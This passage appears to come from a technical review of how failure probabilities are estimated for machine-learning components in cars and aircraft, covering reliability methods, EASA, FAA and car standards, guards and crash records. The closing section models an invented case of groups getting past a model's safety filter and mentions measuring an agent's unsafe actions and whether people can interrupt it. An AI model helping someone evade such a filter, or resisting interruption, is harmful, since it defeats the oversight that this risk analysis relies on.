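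At one encounter every 50 hours, this comes to about 1.1 severe or fatal injuries per million hours. In the example, the rate for human drivers is 0.15 per million hours across all scenarios, so this scenario alone is more than seven times the total allowance.

The engineers then use sensitivity analysis to find which inputs contribute most to the risk. In the example, the car's own speed contributes most, while more accurate control would make little difference. Lowering the maximum speed everywhere would make the system much less useful, so the engineers instead limit how much faster the car may drive than the traffic in the next lane, because a jam there causes vehicles to move into the car's path. A ranking of causes like this can be right even when the total risk estimate is far off, so designers can use the simulation before they trust its final figure.

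The published numbers are illustrative, and Werling and colleagues warn that they sacrificed some realism for clarity. One example repeats the 0, 1 and 2 misses in 1,000 trials but wrongly gives the estimates as 0.0001, 0.0002 and 0.0003, a tenth of the values its formula produces. Because the voting formula multiplies the estimates in pairs, using these values would make the system look 100 times safer than the data support.

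The simulated risk also excludes software bugs and hardware faults. BMW handles software bugs with the qualitative measures in the automotive standard and analyses random hardware failures separately. Werling and colleagues report that the cars on the road are performing within expectations, but give no figures. Outsiders therefore cannot check the failure probability of the approved system, though they can examine the method.

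### When one component feeds the next

Redundant sensors observe the same scene. In a chain, each component receives the previous component's output. For example, a planner decides whether to brake based on a detector's output, so the detector determines the planner's operational profile.

Hamlet, Mason and Woit (2001) point out in *Theory of Software Reliability Based on Components* that a developer who sells a conventional software component cannot know how buyers will use it, and so cannot give it one failure probability that holds for all of them. They propose that the developer instead publish a data sheet that divides the possible inputs into classes and gives a failure probability for each. The system designer then supplies the frequency of each class and works out which inputs each component will pass to the next.

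An earlier version, *Theory of System Reliability Based on Components*, has a worked example with two components. Component A takes a whole number between −65,535 and 65,535, subtracts 13, drops any minus sign and passes the square root to component B. The designer expects 30% of A's inputs to be negative, 10% to be zero and 60% to be positive. Running A on samples from each class shows that 85.0% of the negative inputs and 83.6% of the positive ones lead to outputs above 100, while zero never does. The share of B's inputs that are above 100 is therefore:

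0.3 × 0.850 + 0.1 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.836 = 0.757

The table compares B's inputs in this system with those in a test where every whole number in the range is equally likely.

| Input to B | B's failure probability | Share in the even test | Share when A supplies the inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or less | 0.1 | 50.0% | 0% |
| 1 to 10 | 0 | 0.01% | 10.2% |
| 11 to 100 | 0 | 0.07% | 14.1% |
| Above 100 | 0.02 | 49.9% | 75.7% |
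| **Overall** | | **0.060** | **0.015** |

B fails a quarter as often after A as in the even test, because A almost never sends it the inputs that it handles worst. A different first component could just as easily make B fail more often. A itself fails on 0.0036 of its inputs, so the chain works with a probability of about 0.9964 × 0.985, or 0.981. (The published answer is 0.883, because the calculation mistakenly treats A as failing on every zero.)

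Multiplying the two reliabilities again assumes independence, and Hamlet and colleagues acknowledge that a chain can violate this assumption. When A makes an error, it may send B an input that a correct A would not have sent. The method also assumes that all inputs within a class are equally likely, which is a strong assumption for camera images, where a class such as "rain at night" can contain both easy and very hard scenes. Mason (2002) later questioned whether the method would scale to large systems and whether designers could know the input profile accurately enough.

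### A confusion matrix in place of a network

A perception network with millions of weights is hard to include in a model of a whole car, so analysts often use the network's confusion matrix instead, a table of how often it produces each output for each true state of the world. The numbers below are invented.

| What is there | Network reports a pedestrian | Network reports a cyclist | Network reports nothing |
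|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Cyclist | 0.10 | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| Nothing | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.998 |

At each step, the model of the car draws the network's report at random, using the probabilities in the row for what is really there. The planner acts on the report, and the car moves. A program called a probabilistic model checker can calculate the probability that the car ever reaches a dangerous state.

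The matrix also gives the planner's operational profile, much as the data sheet did for component B. If 2% of images contain a pedestrian, 1% a cyclist and the rest neither, the network reports a cyclist in about 1.06% of images, and about one in six of those reports is wrong. Testing the planner on perfectly labelled scenes leaves out these wrong reports.

A matrix is more informative than a single failure probability because different errors can have different consequences. If the planner brakes for both pedestrians and cyclists, confusing the two may be harmless, and only the 0.01 and 0.02 in the last column contribute to the probability of failing to brake.

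The weak point is the assumption that errors are independent from one step to the next. Suppose a network misses a pedestrian in 10% of images, and a car fails to brake only if the network misses the same pedestrian in five images in a row. If the misses are independent, the probability of this is 0.1⁵, or 0.00001. But errors tend to persist, as they did in the image sequences of the No Entry sign. If a miss is followed by another miss 80% of the time, the probability of five in a row is 0.1 × 0.8⁴, or about 0.04, which is roughly 4,000 times higher even though the network's confusion matrix is the same.

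Analysts can correct this by adding memory to the model. They might use one matrix after a correct report and another after a miss, or add a hidden condition, such as glare, that lasts for several images and has its own matrix. Each addition needs its own test data, recorded as sequences. Alternatively, they can treat each whole encounter as one test, as in the conformal bounds on complete runs of the racing car.

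### Contracts and intervals

Engineers can also combine components through contracts, an approach called assume-guarantee reasoning. A contract states what a component guarantees as long as its surroundings satisfy some assumption. If each component's guarantee satisfies the next one's assumption, engineers can verify the components one at a time and then draw conclusions about the whole system.

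Mertens, Quatmann and Katoen (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning for Probabilistic Automata with Uncertainty*, give an example with a sender, a broadcast channel and a receiver:

1. The sender has a collision with a probability below 0.1.
2. If the probability of a collision is below 0.1, the channel broadcasts the message with a probability of at least 0.8.
3. If the probability of a broadcast is at least 0.8, the receiver gets the message with a probability of at least 0.7.

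The message therefore arrives with a probability of at least 0.7. Multiplying 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 to get about 0.5 would count the earlier losses more than once, since each guarantee already allows for them.

For a car, the detector's contract might require it to miss at most 0.1% of pedestrians in daylight on dry roads. Even with contracts, these models must represent common causes explicitly, because they draw each component's random outcomes independently at each step. If low sun affects two detectors, for example, the model must include the sun as an input to both.

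Mertens and colleagues extend the method to probabilities that nobody knows exactly. An unknown probability can be either a parameter, which has a single value throughout the model, or a range, from which a different value may apply at every step, as if an opponent were choosing it.

The range for the system figure depends on whether the components share one parameter for operating conditions or each have a separate range. Suppose that between 10% and 30% of a car's demands occur in rain. The camera fails on 1% of demands in rain and 0.1% in dry weather, the radar's rates are the reverse, and a failure of either is dangerous. If the share of rain is a single parameter, the two probabilities always add up to 0.011, because more rain raises the camera's probability by as much as it lowers the radar's. If the analyst works out a separate range for each sensor and adds them, the total ranges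 from 0.0092 to 0.0128. This wider range is safe but includes values that cannot occur, since it allows a different share of rain for each sensor.

Mertens and colleagues prove that contracts remain valid for parameters if engineers verify each contract for every value in the permitted region. They also prove a rule for showing, one component at a time, that raising a parameter can only move the result in one direction. For example, if a higher miss probability never makes the car safer, the analyst needs to check only the highest value. For ranges, the rules hold when the opponent may take past events into account and any mixture of two permitted distributions is also permitted. They do not carry over directly when the opponent must make one choice and keep it, or when analysts use a common shortcut for combining intervals. A frozen network in stable conditions has an unknown but fixed failure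 probability, so a parameter usually describes it better than a range.

These methods treat the limits as certain, but limits from tests can be wrong. The chance that at least one is wrong can grow with the number of limits, as it did for the leaves of an uncertainty wrapper.

Ranges can still express uncertainty about how failures depend on each other, which a single number in a fault tree cannot. In the automatic brake, the detector misses 0.001 of pedestrians and the backup misses 0.01. If the analyst doesn't know how these failures are related, the share of pedestrians missed by both is at most 0.001, because it can't exceed the share missed by the detector. Adding the brakes' failure probability of 0.000001 gives an upper limit of 0.001001 for the hazard, 91 times the original figure of 0.000011, which assumed independent failures.

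Testers can lower that limit by running the backup on the pedestrians whom the detector missed, about 30 in 30,000 encounters. If the backup finds them all, the rule of three limits its miss probability in such encounters to about 0.1, and the hazard to about 0.0001. To justify the 0.01 in the original tree, testers would need about 300 such pedestrians, and therefore about 300,000 encounters, as many as they would need to test the two sensors together as a black box.

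## What standards and regulators accept

Even a well-measured failure probability is of little use to a developer if the regulator won't accept it as evidence. European aviation guidance formally includes a learned component's failure probability in the safety assessment. The car standards set numerical targets for hardware and for whole vehicles, but leave developers to set the target for the learned component.

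### From a test metric to a failure probability in aviation

For conventional programs, EASA keeps to the usual division, in which only hardware fails at random and nobody calculates a reliability for the software. Its 2024 concept paper on machine learning departs from this. Where a safety assessment has to be quantitative, EASA wants performance metrics to give "a conservative estimation of the probability of occurrence" of each of the component's failure modes. (Pai had complained of this inconsistency on the mailing list in 2023.)

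The concept paper outlines one way to get such an estimate. Slightly condensed, it runs as follows:

1. The developer describes what goes into the model and what should come out, including the conventional processing before and after it, and lists the ways in which the component can fail.
2. The developer chooses metrics that bear on those failures, and works out what each metric implies for the probability of each failure.
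3. The developer adds a margin for the generalisation gap, which is the amount by which the error on new inputs may exceed the error on the training data.
4. The developer calculates how the later processing changes the probability.
5. The developer looks for conditions in which the errors are concentrated and deals with those separately, for instance by changing the architecture or restricting the use.

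The margin in step 3 can decide the outcome. In this example, a network like Pai's misses the No Entry sign in 6% of its training images, and software then confirms the sign if the network finds it in at least six of 12 images. The component may miss at most 0.0002 of signs. The table applies Pai's formula, which assumes independent misses, with three margins.

| Margin for new inputs | Miss rate per image used in the calculation | Probability of missing a sign |
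|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | 0.0000017 |
| 3 percentage points | 9% | 0.000025 |
| 10 percentage points | 16% | 0.001 |

The network is the same in every row, but with the largest margin the component exceeds its limit by a factor of five. EASA suggests that a developer in this position either constrain the training to get a tighter bound or change the system around the network. The developer may also estimate the gap from separate validation data. For a deep network, this is usually the only way to get a margin small enough to use.

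EASA warns that the errors in this calculation are averages. A generalisation bound holds for almost all training sets, but only on average over all inputs, so it gives little information about the error rate on an approach to the sign in heavy glare. Step 5 is meant to deal with this, but it works only for conditions that the developer finds. EASA acknowledges in a footnote that relating probability in machine learning to safety analysis is "challenging" and needs further investigation.

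EASA's guidance on redundancy is less specific. If developers duplicate a function to make it more reliable, EASA expects them to confirm the improvement, for example by checking that the two versions' errors are uncorrelated. It gives no threshold for correlation, although a tiny correlation can double how often two reliable components fail together, and testers might need many millions of demands to detect it.

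Applicants also have to check the estimate against data from real use. EASA wants them to define metrics, thresholds and evaluation periods in advance, record data in service, and check that their assumptions about the operational design domain still hold. It suggests using these data to update the original safety analysis, so an applicant would have to correct an initial estimate that proved too optimistic.

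### Why the most critical functions are excluded

EASA will at first accept learned components only if no part of them is at assurance level A or B, the two strictest levels for airborne equipment. It also forbids developers from assigning part of a learned component a lower level than the whole. EASA bases these restrictions on limited operating experience and the lack of accepted methods for meeting some of the hardest objectives, and it plans to revisit them later.

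The boundary is close to the strictest failure rate that testing can demonstrate. Level C corresponds to major hazards, and a hundred aircraft flying non-stop without a failure could show that the limit for these is met in about four months. The limit for hazardous failures, which correspond to Level B, is a hundred times stricter, so the same fleet would need 34 years. EASA does not give this as its reason, but a regulator who wanted to accept measured failure rates only where developers can obtain them would draw the line in about the same place.

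The FAA, the American regulator, started from a single product. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer contrast its practice of agreeing on evidence case by case with EASA's "standards first" approach. Their example is a Collins Aerospace function that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot, using a compact neural network in place of an algorithm that needs much more computing. The stakes were low because the pilot makes the decision and the function is at level D, so Collins chose it as a trial.

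Collins gave the FAA descriptions of the network, its operational design domain, and its training data and process, along with test results for accuracy and reliability. Collins and the FAA then agreed on how this evidence could satisfy the existing rules, and the FAA recorded the agreement in an approved document covering several kinds of equipment. The hazard limit associated with level D is about 0.001 per flight hour, so the agreement does not show what the FAA would accept for a function that could cause an accident.

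### The drafts of 2025 and 2026

EASA is now turning its guidance into rules. It published its first rule proposal on 10 November 2025 and a proposed third issue of the concept paper on 3 June 2026, according to its paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific regulators (EASA, 2026). *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that comments on the rule proposal closed in March. EASA had not yet published its responses in September. A second proposal will apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation.

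The proposal keeps the limit on critical functions in some form. EASA told the trade publisher Halldale, for *Navigating the Runway*, that the proposal starts by "limiting the criticality level of AI systems" and rules out models that go on learning in service. It is less clear whether the proposal keeps the failure probabilities. EASA summarises it as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, and EASA (2026) announced the third issue as an extension to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation. Neither summary mentions a conservative probability for each failure mode or the warning about averages. The conference paper lists "How is the evidence linked to the safety assessment?" among the questions that authorities might ask applicants, which leaves much of the explaining to the applicant.

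The third issue may also lower the required assurance level by one for a system that demonstrably makes operations safer overall, according to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the issue's opening chapters. The reduction would never apply to the most catastrophic failure conditions. Certification has traditionally considered what happens when a system fails and given no credit for accidents it prevents, so this change would give developers a new reason to measure whole systems.

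Industry's own standard is still a draft. SAE International, an American standards body, and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, are writing it jointly as ARP6983 and ED-324. A first ballot in 2025 drew about 1,800 comments. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides on the seventh draft, gave June 2026 as the target for publication. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's page for the working group, *WG-114*, still listed the standard as a draft, with a new target of 31 December.

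The draft covers models that were trained on labelled data and no longer change. For aircraft, its limit is level C, the same as EASA's. For air traffic control software, it goes one level higher than EASA's 2024 limit, so a developer could follow the draft and still build an application that EASA would not accept.

The committee differs from EASA on failure probabilities. Its slides describe a deployed model as software that is "either correct and qualified" or incorrect and not qualified, and treat only the supporting hardware as random. This resembles Tudor's claim that software either works or it doesn't. But the same slides equate safety in machine learning with performance at set thresholds and an accepted level of error. The two statements are consistent if the error rate is part of the requirement. A network that is allowed to miss the sign in 10% of images is then "correct" if it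 misses 8% and "incorrect" if it misses 12%. A developer still needs statistics to determine whether the network is correct, and an analyst still needs to know how the permitted 10% of misses affects the hazard.

### Three standards for cars

Car makers have to read three documents together. ISO 26262, the functional safety standard, covers malfunctions of electronic systems. At its strictest level, random hardware failures may violate a safety goal at most about once in 100 million hours. It sets no equivalent figure for software. ISO 21448, from 2022, covers hazards that remain when nothing is broken, such as a camera that cannot make out a pedestrian against a low sun. Developers set a criterion for the remaining risk and turn it into a validation target, such as a number of hours the vehicle must drive without hazardous behaviour. ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, adds requirements for learned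 components, including their data, their training and the argument that they are safe enough for their role in the vehicle.

Under this division, the first standard covers a pedestrian missed because of a loose camera cable, and the other two cover a pedestrian missed because the network's training data included no wheelchairs. An analyst would want a failure probability for the network in the second case.

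Werling and colleagues, the BMW engineers, complain that none of the three shows how to turn a risk limit for the vehicle into targets for its components. Their example of a vehicle blocking the lane shows why a general formula is hard to write. The car may fail to react in at most one in two million encounters, and it brakes if at least two of its three sensors detect the obstacle. If the sensors are equally good and fail independently, each may miss about 0.04% of obstacles. If all the misses fall in a hard 1% of encounters, and are independent within it, each sensor may miss only about 0.004% of all obstacles. The same limit for the vehicle therefore gives sensor targets that differ by a factor of ten, and developers can learn which case applies only by testing the sensors together.

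A standard could still require developers to state which dependence they assumed and how they checked it. Hawkins partly does this in a stop-sign example under ISO/PAS 8800, tracing the requirement on the network back to the number of signs the car may miss.

The wider ISO and IEC work on functional safety and AI is less prescriptive. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models, Agentic AI* (2026) describes ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in 2024, as covering the properties, risk factors, methods and constraints of AI in safety-related systems. As a technical report, it provides information but imposes no requirements. It sorts AI technology into three classes: technology that existing safety standards can handle, technology that they can handle with additional methods, and technology that no known methods can make acceptable. ISO and IEC have been preparing a technical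 specification, TS 22440, to add requirements. Until such requirements are in force, a manufacturer outside aviation and the car industry has little official guidance on how to use a network's failure probability.

### Guards around the learned component

In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024), Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby prefer to depend as little as possible on a learned component's failure rate. They start from the classical principle that engineers should understand a critical component's behaviour almost completely, but consider this infeasible for learned components. They therefore want to surround such a component with guards, which are simpler parts that check or override it and that engineers can assure by conventional means.

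Rushby had earlier helped to work out how a guard and a measured failure probability can be combined. In 2012, Littlewood and Rushby considered a system with two channels, either of which can keep it safe. Channel A is complex and has a known failure probability. Channel B is simple enough that it may contain no fault at all. They proved that:

probability that both fail ≤ failure probability of A × probability that B is imperfect

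Both A and B can fail only if B contains a fault, because a perfect B never fails. Whether B contains a fault is settled before a demand arrives, so it doesn't depend on which demand comes. Multiplying A's failure probability by the probability that B is faulty is therefore valid, even if a faulty B would fail on exactly the same demands as A. If a detector misses 0.001 of pedestrians and there is a 1% chance that the guard is faulty, the probability that both fail is at most 0.00001. This is the same product as in the original fault tree, but without the assumption that the two sensors fail independently. This reasoning may also answer Rushby's conundrum about assurance levels, since more rigorous development could reasonably raise the probability that a program is perfect.

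The 1% is hard to justify, however, and the whole fleet shares the risk because every car has the same guard. If that guard is faulty, every car may have a failure probability of up to 0.001, and the average over guards that might have been built may understate the risk to passengers.

The larger difficulty is that guards often need perception. A conventional program can check that an aircraft is taxiing below a speed limit, but a program that overrides a pedestrian detector must itself detect pedestrians. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that such guards may need learned perception too. They suggest limiting the trust placed in it by using diverse sensors, several layers of defence, and very small operational domains within which perception is easier to assure. No one would claim that a learned guard is probably perfect, so the theorem is of little use there, and the analyst must again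 measure how often the guard and the component it guards fail together.

People who want failure rates for components can accept the guard and still ask how often it will have to act. If the detector misses 1 in 10 pedestrians instead of 1 in 1,000, the limit above rises a hundredfold, to 0.001. Only a guard that catches every failure makes the learned component's failure rate irrelevant to safety. Christensen and colleagues come close with their stored corrections, but only because they could list and test every combination of inputs.

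### Crash records of whole systems

Another way to avoid needing a failure rate for the component is to count the finished system's accidents. Robotaxis have now driven far enough for such counts to be informative. In 2025, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, most of them at the robotaxi company Waymo, compared its crashes over 56.7 million miles without a human driver with benchmarks for human drivers on similar roads in the same cities. The cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%). Injury crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists were also significantly rarer, and none of the 11 crash types was significantly more common.

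This evidence avoids most of the problems in the earlier sections. The demands are real, the failures are crashes, and the crash count already includes the effects of any dependence between components. The company supplied the evidence itself, but it had to report these crashes to the US road safety regulator. The record, which ends in January 2025, was still too short to assess the rate of deaths. At the American average, human drivers would have been involved in about 0.6 deaths over that distance, so even a record with no deaths would have shown little.

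A crash record cannot show how well any one component works. Two fleets could both hit one pedestrian in 100,000 encounters even if one had a much worse detector. Suppose the first fleet's detector misses one pedestrian in 10,000, and the rest of the car prevents nine out of ten of the resulting collisions. The second fleet's detector misses one in 1,000, but the car drives so cautiously that it avoids 99 out of 100. If both companies then made their cars drive faster, and the rest of the car prevented only half of the collisions, the second fleet would hit ten times as many pedestrians as the first.

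The main reply from engineers who want component figures is that a crash record describes one combination of software, roads and driving style. A company that wants to change any of these needs to know which parts of the system the good result depended on. The record is also available only after people have ridden in the cars. Werling and colleagues calculate a failure rate before release because testing the blocked lane alone would take millions of trials without a failure. The two approaches can check each other. If the calculated rate is far below the observed one, the analyst has probably missed a common cause.

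### Bands for general-purpose AI

Neither approach transfers easily to general-purpose AI. The most serious harms are too rare for analysts to estimate their frequency from past cases, and nobody wants to wait for more cases. In their paper on open problems in risk modelling, Jackson and colleagues doubt that analysts can even list the ways a large language model may fail. An analyst who still needs an estimate can give each step towards a harm a probability range, such as "between 1% and 10%", instead of a single figure.

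Safety engineering has long used bands. The integrity levels in IEC 61508, for example, are bands of failure probability, each a factor of ten wide. But the uncertainty grows when an analyst multiplies bands together. In an invented case, between 10 and 100 groups a year try to get dangerous instructions from a model, between 1% and 10% of them get past the safety filter, and between 0.1% and 1% of those that get past it cause serious harm. The product ranges from 0.0001 to 0.1 incidents a year, or from one incident in 10,000 years to one in ten years.

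The product reaches its extremes only if all three values lie at the same end of their bands. If the values are independent and each is equally likely to lie anywhere in its band on a logarithmic scale, there is a 90% chance that the product is between about 0.0005 and 0.02. That narrower range still spans a factor of 46. It also assumes that the errors are independent, which is doubtful when the same experts supply all three bands and may be too optimistic about each.

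A wide band can still be enough to decide whether to release a system. If the developer would tolerate one incident a year, even the top of the range is acceptable. If the tolerable rate is one incident in 1,000 years, which lies inside both ranges, the estimate cannot justify a release, but the developer can see which band to narrow first.

A component's failure rate is useful here even to those who distrust it. If testers measure the filter's failure rate against realistic attackers to within a factor of two, the full range shrinks from a factor of 1,000 to a factor of 400. For AI agents, *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models, Agentic AI* proposes quantitative evidence for safety analysis based on an agent's whole course of action, including how often it takes an unsafe action and whether people can interrupt it. Such measurements would replace some of the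 experts' guesses, but they would not narrow the range for how many people will try to misuse the model, which alone makes a tenfold difference to the total in the example.
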